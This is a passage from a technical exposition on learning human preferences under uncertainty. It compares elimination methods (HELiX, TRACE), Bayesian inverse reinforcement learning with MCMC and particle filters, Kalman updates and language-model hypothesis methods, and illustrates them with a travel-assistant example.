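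They tested the method in simulation, with a program that ranked pairs by the true reward and then flipped some of the labels in each batch. The comparison method fitted three Bradley-Terry reward models to the same kind of data. The table gives the average score over five runs, measured by the true reward:

| Task | Planning with the true reward | Bradley-Terry, no false labels | Batch cutting, no false labels | Bradley-Terry, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
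|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Standing up (humanoid) | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With true labels, the two methods perform similarly on the first two tasks. With 30% false labels, batch cutting keeps most of its performance, while the Bradley-Terry models lose about 35% to 70% of theirs. Part of this advantage comes from setting γ to the actual rate of false labels, which a designer would rarely know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% false labels, performance dropped sharply at γ = 0 but hardly changed at γ = 0.3, so it is better to guess too high than too low. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones. Someone who misunderstands the question may answer most of a batch wrongly in the same way, and the vote then counts against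 the correct reading.

### Elimination when the feedback is a remark

A system can check a reading against the label in a comparison, but a remark such as "this is too much hassle" has no label. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes a separate test for contradiction, called a hypothesis verifier. Given an action, the remark it prompted and a hypothesis, the verifier returns a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means the remark is consistent with the hypothesis. A hypothesis here is any text that fully determines the reward, such as a description of a user's taste in films.

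Their algorithm, HELiX, averages each hypothesis's losses over all the feedback so far. It keeps a hypothesis if its average is within a tolerance of the lowest average, and otherwise deletes it permanently. A hypothesis can therefore survive a contradiction if the tolerance is wide enough at the time. In the travel example, suppose the loss is 1 when a choice contradicts a reading and 0 otherwise. After choice 1, the averages are 0 for E and S and 1 for C. After choice 2, they are 0.5 for E and C and 0 for S. After choice 3, all three are 1/3. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1, the assistant would have deleted C and E before the third choice, and S would have remained only because of the order of the choices. The tolerance has to start wide and shrink as feedback accumulates.

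At every step, HELiX also checks whether one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses. If so, it stops exploring and takes that action, even if the hypotheses disagree about everything else. An assistant left with E and S can book a late nonstop if there is one at the right price. When no action is best under all the hypotheses, HELiX follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Either the action earns that reward or the feedback that follows counts against the hypothesis.

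Xu and colleagues prove that the total regret of this procedure, the reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action, grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The proof requires that the set of hypotheses include the true one and that the true one have the lowest expected loss for every action. Individual remarks may mislead as long as they don't do so on average.

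The procedure learns faster when the remarks are more informative. The researchers consider a hidden solution with L steps and a fixed number of possibilities for each step. If the feedback reveals only whether the whole attempt was right, the difficulty grows exponentially with L. With five steps and ten possibilities for each, there are 100,000 possible attempts. Pointing to the first wrong step reduces the measure of difficulty to the order of 50, correcting that step reduces it to the order of five, and giving the whole solution makes it constant. These figures describe a simplified puzzle, but they help to explain why a sentence from the traveller can be as informative as many bookings.

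A verifier that rejects only hypotheses under which the feedback is impossible still discards information. In the researchers' example, three hypotheses put a coin's probability of heads at 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A single head eliminates the first. Ten heads in a row would be almost ten million times more probable at 0.5 than at 0.1, but the verifier would keep both hypotheses because the outcome is possible under each.

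In practice, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write several hypotheses consistent with the feedback and score each hypothesis's preferred action under all the others. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this method earned more reward than having the model write one line of reasoning and act on it. The model judged consistency implicitly as it wrote, so the proof, which assumes a reliable verifier, doesn't apply here. The researchers leave open whether language models can propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to the feedback.

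### Testing a requirement before adopting it

If a traveller might or might not have each of 36 requirements, there are more than 68 billion complete hypotheses about what the traveller wants. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) build up one combination, a requirement at a time, instead of listing them all. Their algorithm, TRACE, is meant to avoid treating a requirement extracted from a remark as an established fact. If an assistant wrongly takes "this is too much hassle" to mean "nonstop flights only", it may never show the traveller a good one-stop flight again.

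TRACE starts with an empty set of adopted requirements. It picks a candidate requirement, adds it provisionally, and draws suggestions at random from the options that satisfy the enlarged set. If the user's feedback on a suggestion contradicts one of the requirements under test, TRACE drops the candidate immediately. If the user mentions a requirement that TRACE hasn't adopted, TRACE saves it as a candidate for later. TRACE permanently adopts a candidate that survives a fixed number of suggestions, m. When the budget runs out, TRACE returns an option that satisfies every adopted requirement.

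In one run of the film-recommendation test RecMovie, a simulated user wants sports programmes from the 1980s that are TV shows rather than films. TRACE first tries "film". The user replies that the suggestions are not all TV shows, not all about sport and not from the 80s, so TRACE drops "film" after one round and notes the other requirements. It then tests "TV show", "80s" and "sport" in turn, for 15 rounds each, and adopts all three. The run takes 46 rounds, although the user named everything they wanted in the first reply, and a real person might well have left before the end.

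The algorithm has two variants. TRACE-F uses feedback only to detect contradictions and picks its candidates at random. TRACE-I first picks requirements extracted from earlier remarks, then picks at random when those run out. Both adopt a requirement only after the same test.

The guarantees rest on a simple calculation. If a wrong requirement has at least a probability q of being contradicted in each round, it survives m rounds with a probability of at most (1 − q)^m. With q = 0.3, this is 17% for five rounds and 0.5% for fifteen. Now let H be the number of candidates, K the number of true requirements, δ the acceptable chance of failure and p the chance that an informative remark yields a true requirement that TRACE is missing. The following numbers of tested candidates are enough, with ln the natural logarithm:

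TRACE-F: H · ln(2K/δ)

TRACE-I: (64/p) · (K + ln(4/δ))

In both cases, each candidate needs about ln(2N/δ)/q rounds, where N is the number of tests. For TRACE-I, N doesn't depend on H, so it doesn't grow with the length of the list. But TRACE-I's formula has a large constant, so it gives fewer tests than TRACE-F's only when the list is long. With three true requirements, δ = 0.05 and p = 1, the formulas give 473 tests for TRACE-I, and 173 for TRACE-F with 36 candidates. TRACE-F's number passes 473 at about 100 candidates.

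These are worst-case figures, and TRACE-I did much better in practice. One experiment used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. As the number of candidates increased from 9 to 60, TRACE-F's average number of tests rose from 9 to 51 and its success rate fell from 100% to 74%. TRACE-I's average rose from 4 to 18, and it succeeded at least 99% of the time.

One comparison on RecMovie gave every method the same feedback and the same maximum number of attempts. Each simulated user wanted some combination of type, period, genre and age limit, out of 36 candidate requirements. TRACE-I satisfied 73% of 100 users with 20 recommendation lists, including the final answer, and 86% with 60. The alternatives prompted a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with the conversation history, in some cases after it had criticised its own answers. They satisfied at most 42% with 20 lists and 48% with 60.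 TRACE-I used no language model here, because the feedback followed templates that simple rules could decode and the suggestions came from a filtered catalogue. The result therefore shows that keeping explicit requirements works better than relying on a small model to track them, but it gives little indication of how a much stronger model would do.

A more direct test of the repeated checks compares TRACE-I with versions that use the same decoded feedback but adopt every requirement immediately. At its default settings, TRACE-I satisfied 90% of the users, while the best version without checks satisfied 23%. The researchers then replaced some of the extracted requirements with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong decade. With one in five wrong, TRACE-I satisfied 74% of users and immediate adoption satisfied 16%. With half wrong, the figures were 60% and 8%.

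In all of these tests, however, the contradiction detector still received the correct feedback. When Li and colleagues replaced the rule-based detector in TRACE-F with Qwen3-4B, the share of runs in which any suggestion satisfied the user fell from 57% to 21%. TRACE adopts requirements cautiously but drops one after a single contradiction. If the detector misclassifies "I also wanted something from the 90s" as an objection to comedies, TRACE will discard a true requirement, just as strict elimination does. Missing feedback did far less damage. With 70% of the remarks blank, TRACE-I still found an acceptable suggestion in 87% of runs, compared with 95% with every remark.

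### Where deletion is safe

The proofs for all these methods assume that the starting set includes the true reading. TRACE also needs a finite list of candidates, which is easy to write for films sorted by decade and genre. A list for travellers is harder to write because they may care about landing before a child's bedtime, and testing can't find a requirement that isn't on the list.

A requirement can pass the tests even if the person doesn't have it. Suppose the traveller cares only about avoiding early departures, and TRACE tests "nonstop". The traveller will complain about early flights but never about the lack of a stopover, so "nonstop" passes. Li and colleagues count this as harmless because some of the best options satisfy the extra requirement. Their guarantee for TRACE-I excludes such cases, since it assumes that every wrong candidate is incompatible with the true requirements,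 as the wrong decade would be. The assumption fails for E and S because a late nonstop flight satisfies both. The mistake would matter on a day when every late flight had a stop.

Adopting exactly the right set of requirements doesn't ensure a good plan. In a test on 50 trip-planning requests, TRACE-I adopted all the listed requirements in 84% of cases when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and in 86% when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote them. The final plan passed every check in 16% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

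Elimination suits requirements that have no exceptions better than it suits preferences that people trade off. A traveller who dislikes early departures may still take one to save £200, so an assistant that sees this booking should not delete E, the reading that they dislike early departures. But if the traveller lacks a visa that a country requires, the assistant should delete every route that needs it, and should not restore those routes because a later booking looks like an exception.

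## Keeping a weighted sample of readings

After the traveller's three choices, strict elimination had no readings left, and fitting a single reading led to a tie that it could only break arbitrarily. Bayes' rule avoids both problems because it lowers a reading's weight instead of deleting it. The arithmetic is easy with three readings, but if a robot's reward function has five features that can each have any weight, there are infinitely many readings, and no system can update them one by one. A system can instead keep a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand reward functions, in which more probable ones appear more often.

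A system keeps a sample mainly because it can't compute the posterior exactly. The denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible reward function, and for the usual response models that integral has no exact solution outside a few special cases.

Sampling also helps when the posterior has more than one peak. If the traveller's feedback fits a departure around 08:00 or around 20:00 but nothing in between, the posterior has a peak at each time. A single best fit keeps only one of these readings, while a sample contains readings from both peaks in proportion to their probability.

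Keeping a sample also stops the assistant from choosing the 14:00 flight, which came from averaging the two hours. The assistant scores each flight under every sampled reading and averages the scores instead of the hours. If a flight is worth taking only within an hour or two of the preferred time, flights around 08:00 and 20:00 get decent average scores and the 14:00 flight gets a poor one.

### A random walk over reward functions

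Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function behind an expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the behaviour usually contains too little information for a single answer. In their example, an expert favours an action that leads by chance to one of three places, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may be after the first place, the second or the third. The paper therefore computes a probability for every reward function R, given the observed behaviour O:

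P(R | O) = (1/Z′) · exp(α · Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) · P(R)

The sum runs over the observed steps. At step i, the expert was in situation sᵢ and took action aᵢ. Q* is the total reward under R that the expert can expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting a little less. Like β in the choice formula, α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. P(R) is the prior, and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one.

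Under the formula as written, adding ten to every reward raises every Q* and so makes the reading more probable, even though it doesn't change which actions are best. Later papers avoid this flaw by dividing each step's term by a sum over all the actions the expert could have taken, as the choice formula does.

Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits probable readings more often. Their version, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function on a grid and proposes a neighbouring one, R̃. It compares the two and moves to R̃ with probability

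min(1, P(R̃ | O) / P(R | O))

The walk therefore always accepts a more probable reading and sometimes accepts a less probable one. If it rejects the proposal, it stays at the current reading and counts it again. Z′ cancels in the ratio, so there is no need to compute it.

The travel assistant can run the same walk over its three readings. After choices 1 and 2, S is nine times as probable as E and about sixteen times as probable as C. A proposed move from E to S therefore always succeeds. A proposed move from S to E succeeds one time in nine, and one from S to C succeeds about one time in sixteen. If each proposal picks one of the other two readings at random, a long walk spends 9.5% of its steps at E, 85.3% at S and 5.3% at C, which are the posterior probabilities.

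Someone who needs one reward function from the sample can take its average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best plan for the average reward function also loses the least reward on average over the posterior. The posterior typically has several peaks, and they consider the average more representative of it than the most probable reading. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier method that returned a single answer, and the resulting plans lost less reward.

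### Making each step cheaper

The comparison step took a lot of computation. To score a proposed reward function, the system needs Q*, which it gets by working out the best way to act under that function. This means solving a whole planning problem for every proposal, including the ones it rejects. PolicyWalk reduces the work by keeping the best plan for the current reward function and checking whether it is still best for the proposed one. If it isn't, a few corrections to the old plan are usually enough.

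That helps in a small world where the system can list every situation, but not in a video game that the system sees as images. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample for an Atari game. The paper's method drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

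They got most of this speed by changing the feedback. They used the Bradley-Terry model to measure how well a reward function explains a ranking of recorded games, rather than how well it explains each action. Scoring a recorded game only requires adding up its rewards, so no planning is needed. They also trained a neural network to summarise each game as 64 features, froze it, and let the walk change only the 64 weights on those features. With 12 recorded games, scoring a proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and a little arithmetic on the 66 pairs of games.

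The trade-off is that the walk can't find a reading that depends on something the frozen network left out. The method also did clearly worse than the older, slower one in small grid worlds when the feedback consisted of more than five near-perfect demonstrations without a ranking.

Brown and colleagues trained game-playing programs on the average of the samples and on the single most probable sample. The average did better in three of five games, including the racing game Enduro, where it scored 488 and the most probable sample scored 135. The most probable sample did slightly better in the other two. The average also beat an earlier method, which fits one reward function to the same rankings, in three games but lost to it in two, so sampling had mixed benefits for game performance.

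The spread of the samples also revealed a problem that their average hid. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the researchers scored a program that never did anything and so kept the game running until it timed out. Its actual score was zero, but its predicted reward averaged 102.5 over the samples, far above the 57.6 of the best real player they tested. At the fifth percentile of the samples, however, its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the real player. Under a minority of the readings, then, the idle program did very badly.

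In Breakout, a similar idle program averaged 41.2. The researchers then ranked just two more games, one by the idle program and one by a good player, and reran the walk, which lowered the idle program's average to −5.0.

Demonstrations without rankings still needed a cheaper walk. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes values of Q* directly and computes the rewards from them:

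R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, E is the average over the situations that might follow, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Computing Q* from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from Q* takes little more than a subtraction. This short calculation also shows the direction in which the posterior rises, so the walk can make longer moves that still end at probable readings. A walk with purely random jumps works less well, as Bajgar and colleagues explain, because it rejects most large jumps, and small ones produce nearly identical samples.

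### When the walk misses a peak

Small jumps cause a worse problem when the posterior has separate peaks, as it does for the traveller who wants to leave at either 08:00 or 20:00. Suppose the two peaks are equally high and a preference for 14:00 is a million times less probable. A walk that starts near 08:00 and moves half an hour at a time has to pass through 14:00 to reach the evening, but it will visit 14:00 only about once for every million visits to 08:00. After a few thousand steps, every sample will almost certainly be a morning reading.

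Those samples would not reveal the mistake, because they would agree with each other and their average would have settled. The assistant would report high confidence in a morning departure. A sample from one walk can therefore be as one-sided as a single fit and look more trustworthy. ValueWalk's longer moves help it explore a peak, but a move that follows the slope of the posterior tends to turn back before it crosses a deep valley.

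Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly when rewards are limited to about 1/N in a world with N states. Their bound on the number of steps contains a factor e^(2b), where b is how far the logarithm of the posterior can dip below a straight line between two readings. For a valley a million times less probable than its peaks, b is about 14 and the factor is about a trillion. Limiting the rewards keeps b small, and Ramachandran and Amir note that the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. But if α stays the same, smaller rewards also make the expert's choices look closer to random, which flattens the peaks. The guarantee therefore covers posteriors with shallow valleys, where the walk was already unlikely to get stuck.

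A common precaution is to run several walks from different starting points. If some end in the morning and others in the evening, the assistant learns that both peaks exist but not how probable each one is, because the number of walks that end at a peak depends largely on where they started.

### Updating the sample as feedback arrives

An MCMC sample is also awkward to update, because each new choice the traveller makes changes the posterior and the old walk no longer matches it. In the experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system reran the walk from scratch after every new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and then 200, 500 or 1,000 more, depending on the test environment.

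A particle filter updates the existing sample instead. Each sampled reading, or particle, has a weight, and *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) defines the approximation as a set of such particles whose weights add up to one. When new feedback d arrives, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that feedback and normalises, which means dividing by the total:

wᵢ(new) = wᵢ · P(d | hᵢ) / Σ wⱼ · P(d | hⱼ)

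The system then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one, in proportion to the weights and with repeats allowed, and giving them all equal weight. Probable readings now have several copies and improbable ones may have none, so the system concentrates its computing time on the probable ones. Finally, it changes each copy slightly so that the copies explore similar readings instead of repeating the same one. The process repeats with each new piece of feedback. It works for any kind of reading that the system can score and alter, including readings written as sentences.

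*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reverses the roles, with a person learning a robot's reward function. Each particle is a set of reward weights that the person might believe the robot has. The filter updates these guesses after each demonstration, and the researchers used it to choose a series of demonstrations and tests for their user study.

For the travel assistant, three particles are enough, one for each reading. Without resampling, the weights are simply the posterior probabilities:

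| After | E | S | C | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| Choice 1 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 2.21 |
| Choice 2 | 0.095 | 0.853 | 0.053 | 1.35 |
| Choice 3 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.134 | 2.54 |

Choice 2 favours S over E, and E's weight drops to 0.095. Choice 3 favours E over S, and E's weight rises to 0.433, level with S. E could recover because it had kept a small weight, whereas elimination had deleted it by then.

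The last column measures how many particles are doing useful work. The effective sample size is

N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 3 when the three particles have equal weights and 1 when one particle has all the weight. After choice 2 it is 1 / (0.095² + 0.853² + 0.053²), or about 1.35, so the three particles are worth little more than one.

### How resampling loses a reading

Suppose the assistant resamples ten particles after choice 2. On average, about one of the ten will be a copy of E, but the chance that none will be is (1 − 0.095)¹⁰, or about 37%. The chance that all ten are copies of S is 20%.

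Suppose the draw gives nine copies of S and one of C. Choice 3 should bring E back to 0.433, but E has no copies left to reweight, so the assistant gives S a probability of 0.64 and C a probability of 0.36. If the traveller then makes choice 3 again, C rises to 0.74 and the assistant starts booking the cheapest tickets. With all three readings still in the sample, E would have had a probability of 0.78. The filter has in effect deleted, by chance, a reading that the feedback never ruled out.

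Losing E is rarer with more particles. With a hundred, the chance of losing it after choice 2 is about one in 20,000. It also helps to lay the weights end to end from 0 to 1 and pick evenly spaced points from a random start. With ten points, the assistant then misses E about 5% of the time.

Many systems also resample less often. They carry the weights forward and resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, commonly half the number of particles. In the travel example, half of three is 1.5, so the assistant would resample after choice 2, when E has its lowest weight and is most likely to be dropped. A lower threshold would have kept E here, but a system with thousands of particles has to resample eventually, because most of them end up with almost no weight.

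The effective sample size doesn't reveal the damage afterwards, either. Resampling makes all the weights equal, so ten copies of S have an effective sample size of ten, the highest possible. Even ten different particles may amount to a single reading in practice. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) use posterior samples to choose questions, and note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour. A better check is whether the particles still lead to different flight recommendations.

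A lost reading can return if the assistant adds MCMC moves. After resampling, the assistant proposes a change to each particle and accepts or rejects it by the same rule as PolicyWalk. After choice 3, the sample holds nine copies of S and one of C. E and S now fit the three choices equally well, so any proposal to change a copy of S to E will be accepted. If each proposal picks one of the other two readings at random, about half of the nine copies will become E. The assistant must keep the whole record of choices, because the comparison depends on all three, and each move takes more computation as the record grows.

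This works easily with three readings because a proposal can go straight from S to E. With continuous weights, a small move stays near the peak it started from, just as a small perturbation does, so the filter has to try readings from further away. It can draw a few new particles from the prior each time, though these rarely fit when there are many features, or it can propose readings that would explain the latest feedback. It then has to score the new particles on the earlier feedback too, and correct for how it chose them, or they will get too much weight. *Learning to Bias* (2026) is part of research that uses machine learning to improve particle filters, and some of the work it cites trains neural networks to make the proposals.

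None of these remedies removes the problem of scale. *The Bayesian Reflex* warns that particle filters can degenerate in high dimensions. A thousand random particles cover the possibilities well when there are two weights to learn, but when there are hundreds, hardly any particle fits all the feedback, and the one that fits least badly gets nearly all the probability.

### A questionnaire with 2,000 particles

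*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) stays well within these limits. It uses a particle filter to estimate what share of a population would choose each of seven products. Each particle is a list of seven shares, θ₁ to θ₇, that add up to one. For each question, the respondent sees some of the products and picks a favourite. The chance of choosing product i is its share divided by the total share of the products shown.

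They ran 100 rounds with 2,000 particles and simulated respondents, who sometimes skipped a question. There are 120 possible questions, because that is how many groups of two or more can be formed from seven products. The study compared four ways of choosing the next one:

| How the system chose questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.01304 |
| By expected information | 0.01519 |
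| By expected information × chance of an answer, checking every question | 0.01192 |
| The same, checking about two-thirds of the questions | 0.01171 |

An error of 0.0117 over seven products means a typical miss of about four percentage points per product. The run took 2.76 seconds when the system checked every question and 2.28 seconds when it checked two-thirds, so particles take little computing time at this size. The best method of choosing questions reduced the error by only about 10% compared with random questions, and the researchers report one error per method, without a spread. Choosing by information alone did worse than choosing at random, perhaps because it favours questions that people are likely to skip.

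Their filter resamples after every answer and has no perturbation step, so every final particle is a copy of one of the 2,000 initial guesses. If respondents answered all 100 questions, the random draws alone would have left only about 40 different guesses even if the answers had carried no information, and real answers leave fewer. This does limited harm here, because the response model gives the likelihood a single peak and the surviving guesses cluster around it. The experiment therefore supports particle filters as a fast way to update an estimate, but it doesn't test whether they would keep two rival readings for 100 rounds.

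### One bell curve instead of many particles

If the posterior has a single peak, a system can describe it with far fewer numbers. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, keep one Gaussian, or bell curve, over a robot's reward weights. Its mean θ̂ is the best estimate, and its covariance P is a table of how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. For 64 weights, this takes 2,144 numbers, while Brown and colleagues' 100,000 samples contain 6.4 million.

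In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm, which is holding a cup of coffee, away from a laptop. The push also moves the cup away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps only a best estimate will avoid the table from then on. A robot that also keeps P can be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

The update comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements:

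θ̂(new) = θ̂ + K · ΔΦ

This is the correction rule from the section on single fits, with ΔΦ again the corrected path's features minus the planned path's. The only difference is that K replaces the fixed step size α. For a single weight,

K = P·H / (H²·P + N) and P(new) = (1 − K·H) · P

N is the noise in the person's corrections, and H is how much the features of the best path change when the weight changes. If P, H and N all start at 1, the first correction has K = 1/2 and the second K = 1/3, so the robot makes smaller updates as it becomes more certain. Losey and O'Malley add a little to P before each update, because people may not know exactly what they want and what they want may change. Adding to P has much the same effect as perturbing particles.

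The study tested the method only in simulation, with no human participants, using the coffee task and 48 arrangements of the robot, laptop and table. The simulated person was biased in a way the filter doesn't assume, and corrected only the worst point of each path. The robot with the Kalman filter still approached the true weights faster than one that kept only a best estimate, and lost less reward on the way.

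A Gaussian can represent some ties. When the traveller kept choosing late nonstops over early one-stops, every pair of weights that added up to 2.2 fitted equally well, and a long, thin Gaussian along the line of those pairs describes this accurately. But a Gaussian has only one peak. For the traveller who wants either 08:00 or 20:00, the Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation (six hours) peaks at 14:00, a time the traveller never wants.

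It also handles contradictions badly. The formula for P(new) doesn't include the correction itself, and Losey and O'Malley use this to work out how much a correction will teach the robot before the person makes it. But it also means that a correction that contradicts the previous one increases the robot's certainty as much as one that confirms it. Starting from a mean of 0, two corrections that both indicate a weight of 1 leave the robot with an estimate of 0.67 and P = 1/3. If the second indicates −1 instead, the estimate is 0 and P is still 1/3. A sample of particles can become less certain after a contradiction, as it did in the travel example, where the contradictory third choice raised the effective sample size from 1.35 to 2.54.

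Gaussians scale better, although some versions have understated the uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* tried a 2021 method that fits a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior, and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to that method's single estimate of Q*, which ties all the reward functions to one way of acting and makes them look more alike than they should. They instead fit a Gaussian to Q*. Their method learned two Atari games from raw pixels, whereas Brown and colleagues' walk needed a network to reduce the images to 64 features first. They still used samples from ValueWalk in small grid worlds to check the Gaussian's accuracy.

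## Candidate readings written in natural language

E and S fit the traveller's choices best of the travel assistant's three readings, but each implies that one choice was a mistake. Suppose the booking records also show that the traveller had children along for choices 1 and 2 and was alone for choice 3. The reading "wants to avoid stopovers when travelling with children" makes the first two choices likely and has no bearing on the third. Its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, five times that of E or S. If all four readings start out equally likely, this one ends up with a probability of 68%.

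Weights on lateness and directness can't express that reading, because neither feature records who is travelling. A designer could add a feature for children, but only after thinking of it. A language model can write the reading as a sentence after looking at the bookings, and the traveller can read it and object. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a prompt for producing such candidates. Given two options, a language model lists reasons why someone might choose the first, then the same number for choosing the second. Each reason has to be a preference that would also apply to other pairs.

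Sentences are harder to compute with than weights because no formula gives the probability of a booking under a sentence, and there is no obvious small step from one sentence to the next. Researchers have used language models to estimate the probabilities and to propose the steps.

### Goals on a fixed list

An early approach used a language model only to score what the person said. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the assistant a complete list of goals, such as four coloured gems behind locked doors in a grid puzzle. For each goal, a planning program works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together, then turns the next few steps into short formal commands, such as handing over a particular red key. A language model then estimates how likely someone who meant that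 command would be to say "Can you pass me the red key?"

The assistant adds up these probabilities over the commands that the plan could produce. It multiplies the sum by the probability of the person's moves under the plan, and updates the goal's weight by Bayes' rule. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and the assistant infers which one they need from their movements.

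Over 30 puzzles, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from the words alone and 0.31 from the moves alone. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, gave the true goal 0.29 from a picture and the rules. The 100 human participants averaged 0.67, and their answers correlated closely with the assistant's (0.93). These tests concern what someone is trying to reach, a simple kind of want, and the researchers wrote the requests themselves. Tan and colleagues point out that going through every goal, plan and command becomes impractical when there are many.

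### Candidates from a conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does not use a fixed list of candidates. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) had already used language models to add and remove goals during a conversation. In the 2025 paper's example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later rules out dairy. The system, GOOD, keeps several lists of goals as competing candidates. After each round of conversation, a language model writes a few new lists, which can include plausible goals the shopper hasn't mentioned, and removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive.

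One version of GOOD simply asks the model for the most likely list. The other samples 30% of the possible pairs and asks which list in each pair better represents what the user wants. A clear win adds two points to the winner's win score W and two to the loser's loss score L. A tie adds to both win scores if the lists are equally likely, and to both loss scores if they are equally unlikely. GOOD then estimates each list's win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, whose mean is

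(W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

The assistant acts on a list if this mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses give 0.875, which is enough. After one clear loss, a list needs eight clear wins. GOOD removes lists that lose too often.

A reading's win rate can be much higher than the probability that it is true. After choice 1 in the travel example, E and S fit equally well and both beat C. If GOOD compared every pair twice and gave one point for each tie, E and S would both have a win rate of 0.875, and the assistant would act on both, although each has a posterior probability of only 0.474. This does no harm when goals are compatible, as "vanilla" and "no dairy" are, but it makes the assistant overconfident about rival readings. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

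They tested the ranking separately on 30 questions from a multiple-choice dataset. When the 20 candidates included four rewordings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison ranked one of them first every time. Asking a model directly for the best candidate, or for a probability for each, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods, so better ranking helped little without good candidates.

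The main tests concern the preferences of simulated users, played by a language model from written profiles in shopping, household-robot and coding tasks. In each set of tasks, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat a system that reread the whole conversation, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is a lenient standard because the researchers tried seven configurations. Another language model did the scoring, though its scores agreed well with human ratings on a subset of the shopping and robot tasks.

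### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

GOOD has no fixed rule for how much a piece of feedback should change a candidate's weight. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) stays closer to the sampling methods of the previous section. It builds on verbalized machine learning, in which a written instruction replaces a model's numerical weights. A language model applies the instruction to an input and returns a prediction. In a second call, to the "optimizer", the model is shown its mistakes and tries to write a better instruction. The original verbalized machine learning method keeps every rewrite, so a bad instruction can replace a good one.

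The Verbalized Particle Posterior (VPP) keeps ten instructions as particles. The optimizer writes them from the same neutral starting text and a few examples, with different amounts of randomness. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, each particle h then goes through the same steps in every round. It makes predictions for ten examples, the optimizer reads the results and proposes a rewrite h′, and the rewrite makes its own predictions for the same ten examples. VPP accepts the rewrite with probability

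min(1, P(batch | h′) / P(batch | h))

For tasks with labels, a correct prediction counts as probability 0.95 and a wrong one as 0.05, so a rewrite that makes one more mistake than the original has a 1 in 19 chance of being accepted. The same rule could score readings of what the traveller wants. The language model would predict which flight a person who wanted that would book, and VPP would compare the prediction with the actual booking.

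The full Metropolis-Hastings rule has two more factors inside the minimum:

P(h′) / P(h) and q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h)

The first compares the priors. In the second, q(h′ | h) is the chance that the optimizer turns h into h′, and q(h | h′) is the chance of the reverse. VPP leaves both out because it has no practical way to calculate how likely the language model is to write a given text.

Both omissions can change the answer. The reading about children came from looking at the three choices it has to explain, and many other conditions could have fitted them by luck. If it started with a tenth of the prior weight of each other reading, its probability would be 18% instead of 68%, but VPP's acceptance rule has no such penalty. The second factor matters if, for example, E and S fit equally well but the optimizer writes S nine times out of ten, whichever reading it starts from. Every proposal would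 pass, and the particle would spend 90% of its time at S only because the optimizer produces S more often. Zhang and colleagues accept that without these factors the method targets only an approximation of the posterior.

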